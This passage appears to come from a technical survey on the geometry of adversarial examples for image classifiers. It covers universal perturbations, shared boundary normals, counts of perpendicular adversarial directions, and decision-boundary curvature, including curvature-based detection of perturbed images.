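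The constants are loose. If the normals lie entirely in a 100-dimensional subspace, a direct calculation shows that moving along a random direction v in that subspace, or along −v, crosses the boundary for 80% of photographs within about 40 times the distance to the boundary, or 2,000 units. Only half of those photographs cross along v itself, so one random vector would change about 40% of labels. This is close to the 38% measured on CaffeNet, but the match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that every photograph is 50 units from a single flat boundary. Under that assumption, random noise of length 2,000 would change almost no labels, but it changed 10%. Some photographs must lie much closer to the boundary, and a network with 1,000 classes has other boundaries to cross.

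For a linear ImageNet classifier, with m = 999, the bound for δ = 0.2 is 260 times the distance, or about 13,000 units. This is more than six times the length that was enough on real networks. The bound is even larger for deep networks, whose normals typically need more dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore regard the flat-boundary theorem as a partial explanation, and proved a separate theorem for boundaries that curve towards the inputs, where shorter vectors can be enough.

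### A direction or a vector

The theorem guarantees a universal direction, which is weaker than a universal perturbation. For most inputs, at least one of v and −v changes the label, but different inputs may need different signs. In a two-class linear classifier, for example, inputs on one side of the boundary need +w and those on the other side need −w. If the classes are balanced, a single vector can change at most half of the labels, even though the direction works for every input.

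The theorem still gives a bound for single vectors, because the shares of labels changed by v and by −v must add up to at least 1 − δ. The better of the two therefore changes at least (1 − δ)/2 of the labels, or 40% when δ = 0.2. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, since multiplying it by −1 gives an equally valid singular vector, as Khrulkov and Oseledets note for their Jacobian version. Anyone who uses a singular vector as a universal perturbation should therefore try both signs.

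The measured rates of 78% to 98% are well above what the theorem guarantees for one sign. With many classes, a perturbation can avoid the need for opposite signs by pushing all inputs towards the same class. In a linear classifier whose class weight vectors w_i are perpendicular and equally long, moving an input from class i to class t requires raising the score gap f_t − f_i, whose gradient is w_t − w_i. For every other class i, this gradient has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with w_t, so a step along +w_t moves every input towards class t. The step usually has to be longer than the minimal perturbation, because the boundary with class t is rarely the nearest one.

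Universal perturbations do seem to work this way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the label that GoogLeNet most often gave to perturbed photographs of each ImageNet class. For most classes, it was one of a few "dominant labels", although nothing in the algorithm favours particular labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the input space. Lee and colleagues found that a network also assigns a dominant label to the perturbation itself. DenseNet-121 classified one of their perturbations, shown as an image on its own, as a safe, and classified crops of it as brain coral, a puck and a slot machine.

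If a universal perturbation moves most inputs to a dominant label, the normals that matter are those of the boundary with that label. The matrix N instead contains the normal at each photograph's nearest boundary. The two sets may overlap, as they would in a linear classifier, but the shared subspace in N does not by itself explain why a single sign of the perturbation works for most photographs.

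### Lower bounds from margin and alignment

Dohmatob and colleagues derived bounds for any subspace V, without assuming that it contains most of every normal. They consider a two-class network with score gap F and an attacker who can add only vectors from V of length at most ε. The fooling rate FR(V; ε) is the share of inputs from one class whose label the attacker can change. The attacker may choose a different vector for each input, so a high rate implies a universal perturbation only if V is a line, and even then only up to sign and length.

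The bounds depend on the network's margin and on how well its gradients align with V. The margin, m(x) = F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖, is the distance to the boundary given by the linear formula. Two numbers, α and δ, describe the alignment. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, the projection of the unit gradient onto V has length at least α.

In a linear classifier, the best step of length ε in V lowers F by at least αε‖∇F‖ for every aligned input, so the label changes whenever m(x) ≤ αε. In a nonlinear network, the gradient changes along the way. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, and its length at the input is at least β for all but a share γ of inputs. The change can then cancel at most Lε²/2 of the drop in F. If ε ≤ αβ/L, this is no more than half of the drop, which gives

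FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(x) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

For example, suppose V holds 82% of the gradients' energy. With α = 0.5, the earlier theorem on explained energy gives δ = 0.24. If 95% of inputs have a margin of at most 1 and all the gradients are long enough, an attacker with ε = 4 can change at least 95% − 24% = 71% of labels. A second bound covers networks whose gradient stays within θ of its starting value over the whole step. It replaces α/2 with α − θ/β, which gives a tighter bound when θ is small.

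The bounds also show that subspace attacks can succeed without shared normals. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a linear classifier with normally distributed inputs and a random subspace whose dimension is the square root of the input dimension, or 388 for an ImageNet-size input. Perturbations in this subspace about 20 units long can change at least 68% of labels, while a typical input is 388 units long. The attacker succeeds by choosing the best vector in the subspace for each input, whereas a universal perturbation is the same for every input.

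For the top singular vector, V is a line. If this vector holds 60% of the gradients' energy and α = 0.4, the theorem on explained energy guarantees that at least 52% of inputs are aligned. If the smoothness conditions also hold, moving each aligned input along the vector by five times its margin, with the right sign for that input, changes its label. The guaranteed share of inputs is always below the vector's share of the energy, however small α is, so the theorem can prove that the vector changes the labels of most inputs only if it holds more than half of the energy. The guarantee for any one direction is weak when many directions share the energy, as in a 100-dimensional subspace with a slowly falling spectrum.

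Since all the inputs come from one class, the sign of the perturbation is less of a problem here. For a linear classifier, the same sign works for every input. In a nonlinear network, the gradients of one class can still have components of opposite sign along the top singular vector, and the bound counts an input as fooled if either sign works.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the top direction on several networks, including LeNet on handwritten digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, the fooling rate rose quickly with ε, and the bounds held in every case. They proved that the smoothness conditions hold for wide networks with random intermediate weights, and for two-layer networks whose weights barely move during training. They couldn't extend the proof to fully trained networks, so the evidence there is experimental.

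An earlier version of the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues also covers a case where the normals share no subspace. Suppose one class occupies a ball of radius 1, with inputs spread evenly inside it. The normals on its surface point in every direction, yet a fixed step of length 4/√d in any direction takes about 95% of the inputs out of the ball when d is large. The step is tiny compared with the radius, but a typical input is only about 1/d from the surface, so the step is about 4√d times the minimal perturbation. For an ImageNet-size input, that factor is over 1,500, whereas the universal perturbation of length 2,000 on CaffeNet was only about 40 times the typical distance to the boundary. The length of a universal perturbation relative to the minimal perturbations is therefore more informative about shared normals than its length relative to the image.

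### Nearly perpendicular perturbations from one subspace

The original algorithm's result depends on the order in which it processes the photographs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, each from a different random order, and found that the cosine between any two was at most 0.1, an angle of at least 84 degrees. At first, this seems inconsistent with a shared subspace.

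Vectors in the same subspace can easily be nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have a typical absolute cosine of √(2/(πm)), which is about 0.08 in 100 dimensions and 0.002 in 150,000. A cosine near 0.1 is therefore unremarkable for two vectors from a 100-dimensional subspace, but it is about 50 times what we would expect from unrelated vectors in a 150,000-dimensional input space.

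Vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other can also reach the same boundary. If an input lies 50 units from a flat boundary, a vector of length 2,000 reaches it when its cosine with the boundary's normal is at least 0.025. Up to 1/0.025² = 1,600 mutually perpendicular vectors can meet this condition. The algorithm stops at the first vector that meets its target, so processing the photographs in a different order can produce a different vector.

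The limit of 0.1 is compatible with a shared subspace but isn't evidence for one, because cosines of zero would satisfy it too. Five perturbations make ten pairs, and for random vectors, the largest of ten absolute cosines is typically about 0.18 in 100 dimensions and 0.1 in roughly 330. If the perturbations behave like random draws, they therefore probably spread over more than 100 dimensions, although the algorithm does not choose them at random.

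A more direct test would measure how much of a universal perturbation's length lies in the span of the leading singular vectors. Gupta and colleagues did something similar on MNIST and found that their perturbation for the digit 0 had high cosine similarity with the first few singular vectors of the perturbations for individual images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported no such comparison for their ImageNet perturbations.

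Perturbations can also look alike when the cosines between them are small. The five GoogLeNet perturbations differed but had a similar pattern. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) describes a stronger resemblance among perturbations that push images towards one chosen class. Different random starting points produced similar-looking perturbations, and a penalty meant to make them differ mostly rearranged the same patterns across the image. Perturbations for individual bird species varied more than those for birds as a whole. The cosine compares images pixel by pixel, so moving a striped pattern sideways by a quarter of its period makes it perpendicular to the original, though the two look alike. Rearranged copies of a few patterns could therefore span many dimensions.

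This variety makes universal perturbations hard to train away. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten of them for VGG-F and trained the network for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each of about half the training images. A newly computed universal perturbation still changed 76.2% of labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds brought no improvement. In a later analysis, they explain that a network can become resistant to some directions in a subspace while others still fool it.

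## How many independent directions reach the boundary from one input

From a single image, researchers have found dozens of mutually perpendicular directions that each reach the decision boundary after a short step. The boundary's normals can still span only a few dimensions, because a direction can reach a flat boundary while pointing well away from its normal. The number of such directions depends largely on how long a step the attacker may take.

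### The orthogonal-directions lemma

Tramèr and colleagues proved the basic result in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Let g be a gradient in d dimensions and α a number between 0 and 1. The largest number of mutually perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine of at least α with g is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The upper limit follows from the Pythagorean theorem. If g is scaled to length 1 and r_1, …, r_k are perpendicular unit vectors, the component of g along each r_i is the cosine of the angle between them. The squares of these components add up to at most 1, the squared length of g. If each square is at least α², then kα² ≤ 1, so k is at most 1/α².

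A simple construction reaches the limit. Take k perpendicular unit vectors and rotate them together until their sum points along g. Then g = (r_1 + … + r_k)/√k, and its cosine with each vector is 1/√k, which is at least α. In three dimensions, g points along the diagonal of a cube and the vectors are the three edges that meet at the corner where the diagonal starts, so the cosine with each edge is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

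Suppose an input lies 1 unit from the boundary of a two-class linear classifier, and an attacker can move it up to 5 units. A step of 5 units along r moves the input 5(n·r) units towards the boundary, so r needs a cosine of at least 0.2 with the normal n. The lemma gives 1/0.2² = 25 mutually perpendicular directions. They reach the boundary at 25 different points, each about 7 units from the others, but the normal is n at all of them.

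The number of independent directions grows with the square of the perturbation budget. Once the budget is √d times the distance to the boundary, the construction gives d directions, the most that a d-dimensional input space allows. A random direction needs a step of roughly the same size to reach the boundary.

Only part of the 25-dimensional space spanned by these directions is adversarial. A combination of length 5 with positive weights always reaches the boundary, because its weights add up to at least 5 and so move the input at least 1 unit along n. If the weights are random and can be negative, a vector of the same length reaches the boundary only about 16% of the time. The successful directions form a cone around the normal whose edge is 78 degrees from it, and the count of 25 depends on the width of that cone.

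### Counts on trained networks

The distance to the boundary is unknown in a trained network, so Tramèr and colleagues used the gradient of the loss J and guessed how much the loss would have to rise before the label changed. For a rise of γ and a step of length ε, the cosine between each direction and the gradient must be α = γ/(ε‖∇J‖). They built the mutually perpendicular directions for several values of γ, tested the perturbed images on the network, and kept the value that gave the most misclassifications. The construction treats the network as linear, but they counted only directions that made the real network misclassify the image.

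Experiments on MNIST with steps of length 5 found an average of 44.28 directions per image for a fully connected network and 15.18 for a convolutional one. Only some of these directions also fooled a second network. The most vulnerable images had more than 200. By the linear formula, 44 directions correspond to a boundary 0.75 away and 200 to one 0.35 away. For a similar fully connected network, the average distance along the gradient was 1.64, which would give only 9 directions. The average count can be much higher because it depends on the inverse square of the distance, so a few very vulnerable digits raise it a lot.

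The count also depends on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues found 2.58 directions on average when they looked only within the region around each image where the fully connected network is exactly linear. On a version of the network with smooth units, they took the best direction first and then looked for the best one perpendicular to it. This gave 1.00, because the first direction was nearly parallel to the gradient, which left almost no gradient along any perpendicular direction. Each of these figures is the result of one method, not an upper limit for the network.

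*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the count to ImageNet and to perturbations with a max-norm limit. The same square law holds under this limit, so each of k perpendicular perturbations can raise a linear loss by 1/√k times as much as the best single perturbation does. For a standard Inception v3 network, a search capped at 100 directions found more than 50 successful ones for 30% of the 500 photographs tested. For an adversarially trained version at the larger pixel limits, about 80% of the photographs had no successful direction aligned with the gradient, while most of the others had at least 90.

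A search that relies on the gradient can count zero adversarial directions for a photograph even if the boundary is close. This can happen when training on single-step attacks distorts the loss near the photograph so that its gradient no longer points towards the boundary, an effect known as gradient masking.

### The clipping objection

Paiton and colleagues object that the vectors in the MNIST counts were no longer perpendicular when they reached the network. Tramèr and colleagues had clipped pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1. Clipping changes only some of a vector's coordinates, so it changes the vector's direction.

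For example, suppose a two-pixel image is (0, 0.5) and two perpendicular perturbations are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3). Adding the second perturbation to the image gives (−0.3, 0.8), which clipping changes to (0, 0.8). The network therefore receives the perturbation (0, 0.3), which is at an angle of 45 degrees to the first.

Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of clipped vectors was exactly perpendicular. Clipping is especially likely to have this effect on MNIST because more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are already exactly 0 or 1, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, and clipping cancels any change that would push them outside that range.

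The lemma still holds despite this objection, and the clipped vectors may still be linearly independent. But 44.28 is no longer a count of perpendicular directions, and some of the vectors counted may point in fairly similar directions. Clipping probably matters less for colour photographs, because fewer of their pixels are at the minimum or maximum value.

### Fifty directions for every CIFAR-10 image

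To avoid the problem, Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into the search. For each image x, they looked for a perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and κ sets the penalty on length. The solver had to satisfy three conditions: the network misclassifies x + δ, every pixel stays between 0 and 1, and δ is perpendicular to all the directions already found for that image. The first direction approximates the minimal perturbation, and later ones generally have to go further.

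They applied this to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, using a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16. Each architecture had a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The search found 50 directions for each of the 100 images. They stopped it there to save computation, so the true number may be much higher.

Finding fifty directions is more surprising with this search than it would be with the lemma's construction. For a two-class linear classifier, the search would find the normal to the boundary and then fail, because every direction perpendicular to the normal runs parallel to the boundary. For a ten-class linear classifier, an exact search would end after at most nine directions, because the boundary normals span at most nine dimensions.

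If the solver finds true minima and the pixel limits do not interfere, each new direction is the part of the local boundary normal that is perpendicular to all the earlier directions, so the normals at the 50 boundary points are linearly independent. They could still lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions, because independence requires only that each normal has some component, however small, outside the span of the earlier ones.

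The distances grow slowly from one direction to the next, with the largest increases among the first few. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after a step of a given length along the first or the tenth direction:

| Step length | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
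| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The percentages appear to be the network's overall accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that it still classified correctly. On the normally trained network, a step of 0.5 along any of the first ten directions reduced accuracy to 0%. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale.

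An imprecise solver could find ten directions even on a single flat boundary if it missed the normal each time. But by the lemma, ten perpendicular directions can all reach a flat boundary within 0.25 only if the boundary is within 0.25/√10 = 0.08 of the image. The table implies that about 89 of the 100 images had a tenth direction within 0.25, yet for 54 images the search found nothing within 0.1. So for at least 43 images, either the solver missed a much closer boundary point or the directions did not all lead to one flat boundary. Boundaries with several classes and the bending that Paiton and colleagues measured at the boundary points could each explain part of this.

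To check the space between the directions, they also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and searched along each for the boundary. The distances rose smoothly as they added dimensions. However, they kept only boundary points with valid pixel values, which could be as few as 40% of the samples for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The discarded samples probably had longer distances, so the averages may understate the distance to the boundary.

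### Adversarial training and MNIST

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away in all the directions the search found. At length 0.5, the perturbation length used in the ResNet-50's adversarial training, the first direction changed the label of about 28 of the 100 images and the tenth changed 4. The perturbations for this network became noticeable at around the 20th direction, while those for the normally trained network stayed hard to see beyond the 50th. The two normally trained architectures had similar distances to the boundary, and training method affected the distance more than architecture did.

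The adversarially trained network still had 50 directions for every image. Its count at a fixed budget is lower because the distances to the boundary are longer, as the lemma implies for a linear classifier. A lower count therefore isn't evidence that adversarial training changes how many dimensions the normals span.

On MNIST, the distance to the boundary grew much faster from one direction to the next. A step of 2 reduced the normally trained network's accuracy to 1.8% along the first direction, 47.9% along the third and 93.6% along the tenth. For the adversarially trained network, accuracy after the same step was 69.0% along the first direction and 98.6% along the tenth. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the 500 images.

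Paiton and colleagues suggest that the pixel limits make the search harder on MNIST. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the normally trained network, the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range in 90% of the sampled directions. The low count may therefore reflect the digits' black and white pixels as much as the network's boundary, and the slow growth on CIFAR-10 may not hold for every kind of image.

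### Why the number of classes does not limit shared directions

Liu and colleagues derive a bound equal to the number of classes, but it holds only for the class-score gradients at one point. An attack with many steps uses new gradients at each step, so after 40 steps on a 1,000-class network, the total perturbation lies in a space of up to 40,000 dimensions. The bound also treats the network as linear near the input. With ten classes, this approximation would allow an exact search like that of Paiton and colleagues to find at most nine directions, but they found at least 50. The approximation therefore seems to break down within a short distance of the image.

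Their measurements concern the matrix rank of single images. They compared the singular values of each image's colour channels before and after an attack. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs.

This is indirect evidence even about matrix rank, because singular values measure the strengths of an image's components but not their orientations. Rotating all the components slightly leaves every singular value unchanged, but the difference between the original and rotated images can have full rank.

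In a second, more direct test, Liu and colleagues rebuilt perturbations from the top 20% of their singular values and vectors. The median length was 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the original attack, so a successful perturbation of limited rank need not be much longer. But for a 224 × 224 matrix, the top 20% means a rank of about 45, which still leaves 18,135 free parameters per colour channel. Three channels have about 54,400, more than a third of the number of input values, so perturbations of this rank could be entirely different for every photograph.

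Their closest test of shared directions compares black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs and estimate the gradient by trial. They computed gradients for 9,000 images on DenseNet-121, extracted 9,024 principal components, and restricted the trial steps of an attack on another network to the space these components span. The restricted attack performed about as well as an unrestricted one.

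Liu and colleagues did not test a random subspace of the same size, which makes their result harder to interpret. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that how well attacks succeed within a fixed subspace depends on the subspace's share of the input dimensions, and that very small subspaces make attacks difficult even with a large budget. Here the share is 6%. By the scaling rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the shortest successful step in a random subspace of that size would be about four times longer than in the full input space. The principal components may therefore capture more of the gradients than a random subspace would. But a gradient is also easier to estimate by trial in fewer dimensions, which could offset a poor subspace.

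They had much more success with an autoencoder, a network that compresses gradients to a short code and reconstructs them. In one test on bird photographs, it reduced the median perturbation from 2.64 to 0.82. Its decoder is nonlinear, so its outputs need not lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and its success does not show that the normals of different photographs lie in one.

### More pixels and larger class regions

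Higher resolution gives an attacker more dimensions to use. To isolate this effect, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026) reduced the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three datasets: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

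For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to 22 between the smallest and largest images. But Euclidean length is the square root of the mean squared change times the number of values, and larger images have more values. Converting the figures shows that the Euclidean length rose:

| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Euclidean length, 64 pixels | Euclidean length, 400 pixels |
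|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000315 | 0.0000566 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.00000328 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If the images were made larger simply by enlarging each pixel, and a network averaged each enlarged pixel back to its original value, the mean squared change needed to reach the boundary would stay the same. The Euclidean length of the change would grow in proportion to the width of the image, here by a factor of 6.25. The measured lengths grew by factors of only 1.3 to 2.7, so the boundary came closer relative to the length of the image.

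By the lemma, if the boundary is flat and the budget per pixel value is fixed, the number of perpendicular directions is the budget divided by the mean squared change needed. That number would therefore rise by the same factor of 6 to 22, even if the boundary had a single normal.

The size of the network's input cannot explain the whole effect. One of the classifiers uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, yet its mean squared change on the food images still fell by a factor of 6.5 without any defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, the images or the architecture.

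Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of class regions rather than of perturbations. They started from random noise and changed it until a network gave a chosen CIFAR-10 class a probability above 90%. For a standard WideResNet, the resulting images had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas real photographs of one class had about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions tended to be less robust and to have a shorter distance to the region.

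They propose that adversarial examples exist because such regions fill nearly the whole input space. In their simplified model, each dimension missing from a region adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. But even a region with no missing dimensions is about 7 units away in this model, and Paiton and colleagues found boundaries within 0.5 of every test image, so dimension alone does not explain how close the boundary is.

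The figure of 3,060 also depends on the starting points. Uniform noise already varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and if a short step reaches the class, the final images keep nearly all of that variation. This may explain why Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP's region for a string of meaningless letters had about the same dimension as its regions for real descriptions. It could also explain part of the link between dimension and robustness, since a more robust network requires larger changes to the noise.

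A class region can have nearly full dimension even if its boundary has very few normal directions. For example, a two-class linear classifier divides the space of possible images with one flat boundary. The region on each side extends in all 3,072 dimensions, but the boundary has a single normal direction.

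## How the boundary curves along the shared directions

Moving a photograph parallel to a flat boundary never brings it to that boundary, however far it moves. If the boundary curves around the photograph, moving far enough in the same direction or the opposite one reaches it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this to explain why universal perturbations can be shorter than the flat-boundary theorem guarantees.

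### Principal curvature

Let z be the boundary point nearest to an image x, n the normal to the boundary at z, and v a unit vector in the tangent plane there. The plane through z containing v and n cuts the boundary in a curve. The size of the boundary's curvature along v is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits this curve at z. The curvature is positive if the boundary curves around x, like a dome over someone inside it, and negative if it curves away from x, so a bulge pointing at x has negative curvature.

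The formula comes from the score gap F = f_i − f_j, where i is the class of x. Let H be the Hessian of F at z, the matrix of its second derivatives. After a step of length t along v and a step s away from x, the score gap is approximately

F ≈ −s‖∇F‖ + ½t² vᵀHv.

On the boundary F = 0, so s = t² vᵀHv/(2‖∇F‖). A curve that drops towards x by κt²/2 has curvature κ, which gives

κ(v) = −vᵀHv/‖∇F(z)‖.

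Papers that subtract the scores in the opposite order omit the minus sign.

The matrix P = I − nnᵀ removes the part of any vector that lies along the normal. The eigenvectors of −PHP/‖∇F‖ in the tangent plane are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues are the d − 1 principal curvatures. This second matrix also has n as an eigenvector, with eigenvalue zero, which is not a curvature. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures, and it is also the average of κ(v) over random tangent directions v.

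For example, if class i occupies a ball of radius R, we can use F(x) = R² − ‖x‖². On the surface the gradient has length 2R and the Hessian is −2I, so every principal curvature is 2/(2R) = 1/R.

### How curvature shortens the path to the boundary

In a two-dimensional cross-section with x at the origin and the nearest boundary point a distance D directly above it, a flat boundary is a horizontal line at height D. A positively curved boundary is an arc of radius R that peaks at height D and comes down on both sides. R can't be smaller than D, because the sides of the arc would then be closer to x than its peak.

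A horizontal step meets the arc after √(2RD − D²), which is less than √(2D/κ). With D = 1 and R = 50, that distance is 9.9 units in either direction. Tilting the step slightly upwards, to a cosine of 0.05 with the normal, shortens the distance to 7.8 units, and tilting it downwards by the same amount lengthens it to 12.7. If the boundary were flat, the upward step would reach it after 20 units and the other two would never reach it. If the boundary curved away from x with the same radius, none of the three steps would reach it.

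Very little curvature is enough at the scale of the ImageNet experiments. For a photograph 50 units from the boundary and a universal perturbation of length 2,000, the arc needs a radius of about 40,000. Such an arc drops by only 0.03 units within 50 units of its peak. A boundary can therefore look flat near a photograph and still curve enough for the perturbation to reach it, provided it bends the same way over the whole 2,000 units.

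### The curved-boundary theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem, published in *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018). Set every input's distance to the boundary to 1, and let S be an m-dimensional subspace. For almost every input x, draw a random direction v from S and look at the plane that contains v and the minimal perturbation r. The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − β, the part of x's class region within a distance ρ of x lies inside a disc of radius 1/(2k) in that plane. The edge of the disc passes through the nearest boundary point, and its centre lies on the line through that point and x. The conclusion is that a single vector of length at most

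ρ = (1/k)√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + 1/√k

changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write κ for the constant k, but their quadratic approximation omits the usual factor of ½, so k is half the curvature of the disc.

The proof draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. If v is perpendicular to r, it leaves the disc once its length reaches about 1/√k. A random vector also has a component along r, typically 1/√m of its length, which may point away from the boundary. The term containing m is the extra length needed to offset this component for all but a fraction δ of draws. The rest of the argument is the same as in the flat case.

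Unlike the flat-boundary theorem, this theorem guarantees a universal perturbation with a fixed sign and does not require the normals to share a subspace. The bound gets smaller as m grows, because a random vector from a larger subspace has less of its length along any one normal. With a disc of radius 50, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the bound is 31 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 82 times under the flat-boundary theorem for the same m and δ.

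Slight curvature gives a weaker guarantee. The CaffeNet estimate above corresponds to a radius 800 times the distance to the boundary. At that radius, the bound is 383 with m = 100 and 74 with m = 10,000, while vectors perpendicular to the normals would need only 40. So weak positive curvature in a 100-dimensional subspace is not enough for the theorem to explain the short perturbations found on CaffeNet.

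### Tests on LeNet and CaffeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for shared directions of positive curvature in the decision boundary of LeNet, a small network. They computed the projected Hessian PHP at the boundary points nearest to 100 CIFAR-10 training images, averaged the 100 matrices, and took the first m eigenvectors, which span the directions with the greatest average curvature. They then measured the curvature along random directions in this subspace at boundary points near 1,000 validation images. When m was small enough, the average curvature was strongly positive, so the directions generalized to new images.

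Next, they added random vectors from the subspace to validation images. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to change most labels. With small m, these vectors changed nearly 85% of labels, about as many as the original algorithm for universal perturbations, which needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the span of the leading singular vectors of the normals changed fewer labels.

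The 85% rate is hard to explain with one flat boundary near each image. A random vector is as likely to point away from such a boundary as towards it, so the rate would average at most 50%, whichever subspace the vectors came from. Either curvature or additional boundaries would remove this limit. If several flat boundaries with different classes enclose an image, a vector v can push it across one and −v across another. The Hessian measurements are more direct evidence of curvature, because they concern a single pair of classes at a single point.

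Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted cross-sections of CaffeNet's decision boundary in planes containing a photograph's minimal perturbation and a universal perturbation from the original algorithm. The boundary curved strongly towards the photograph, although the algorithm is not designed to find curvature. When a random vector replaced the universal perturbation, the boundary was nearly flat. LeNet showed the same contrast. Some of this contrast follows from the choice of vector, because a vector that changes the label while nearly perpendicular to the boundary's normal has usually met a boundary that bends towards the image.

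### A few curved directions shared across images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, measured all the principal curvatures instead of selecting positive ones. They did this for two convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN (Network in Network), at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 validation images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. The rest were both positive and negative, with a bias towards negative values.

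To test whether images share their curved directions, they collected the most curved principal directions at boundary points near 100 training images and took the leading singular vectors of these directions. Near 1,000 unseen images, LeNet's boundary was much more curved along the first of these vectors than along random ones. The comparison used absolute values of curvature, so it shows that images share these directions but not that the curvature has the same sign. The first vectors looked like Gabor filters, which are small patches of parallel stripes.

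Fawzi and colleagues then measured what fraction of a vector's length lies in the span of the first 200 shared curved directions:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random vector | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spatial gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring the DeepFool figures gives at least 41% and 36% of the average squared length, compared with the 6.5% expected by chance. LeNet was also more sensitive to noise within the subspace than to equally strong noise perpendicular to it. The spatial gradient approximates the change produced by shifting an image slightly. Fawzi and colleagues explain its small share by noting that a good classifier must tolerate such shifts.

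These figures also give a rare estimate of how concentrated adversarial directions are. The 200 leading singular vectors of a set of vectors span the 200-dimensional subspace with the highest explained energy, so for LeNet's perturbations that subspace would have an explained energy of at least 41%. DeepFool's perturbations on LeNet are fairly close to the true normals, so the true normals are probably concentrated to a similar degree.

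Much of the normals lies along curved directions, even though every principal direction at a boundary point is perpendicular to the normal there. Curvature measures how fast the normal turns. Moving a short distance t along a principal direction v with curvature κ tilts the normal n by an angle of about κt, in the plane of n and v, while moving along a flat direction doesn't turn it. If the boundary near many images curves in the same few directions, the normals differ from place to place in those directions, so a normal at one image can have a large component along a curved direction found at another.

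### Negative mean curvature

The bias towards negative values was consistent enough to detect adversarial images. A minimal perturbation moves an image just across the boundary, and the same curvature has the opposite sign when measured from that side. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports a negative mean curvature near natural images and a positive one near perturbed images. The sign correctly identified 97% of natural and 96% of perturbed images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN. (The labels in the results table reverse the two signs, contradicting the text.) On ImageNet, a version of the detection method that averages over the boundaries with all other classes was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet. It was less accurate on larger perturbations, as expected of a method that relies on local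 curvature.

Paiton and colleagues found a similar bias in 2026. They measured the curvature of a ResNet-50's decision boundary on CIFAR-10, at boundary points along ten adversarial directions for each of 50 test images. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, but for the normally trained network the mean curvature tended to be negative, both in the full input space and within the subspace spanned by each image's adversarial directions.

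Measuring at the nearest boundary point may cause some of this bias. Positive curvature there can't exceed 1/D, but negative curvature has no such limit. A tighter positive arc would bring the boundary closer than D. Whether this matters depends on how close the positive curvatures come to the limit, which neither group reports.

The decision boundary was notably more curved within adversarial subspaces than within random ones. This fits the finding that the boundary curves along only a few directions. A random direction mixes thousands of principal directions, most of them nearly flat, so the curvature along it is close to their mean curvature.

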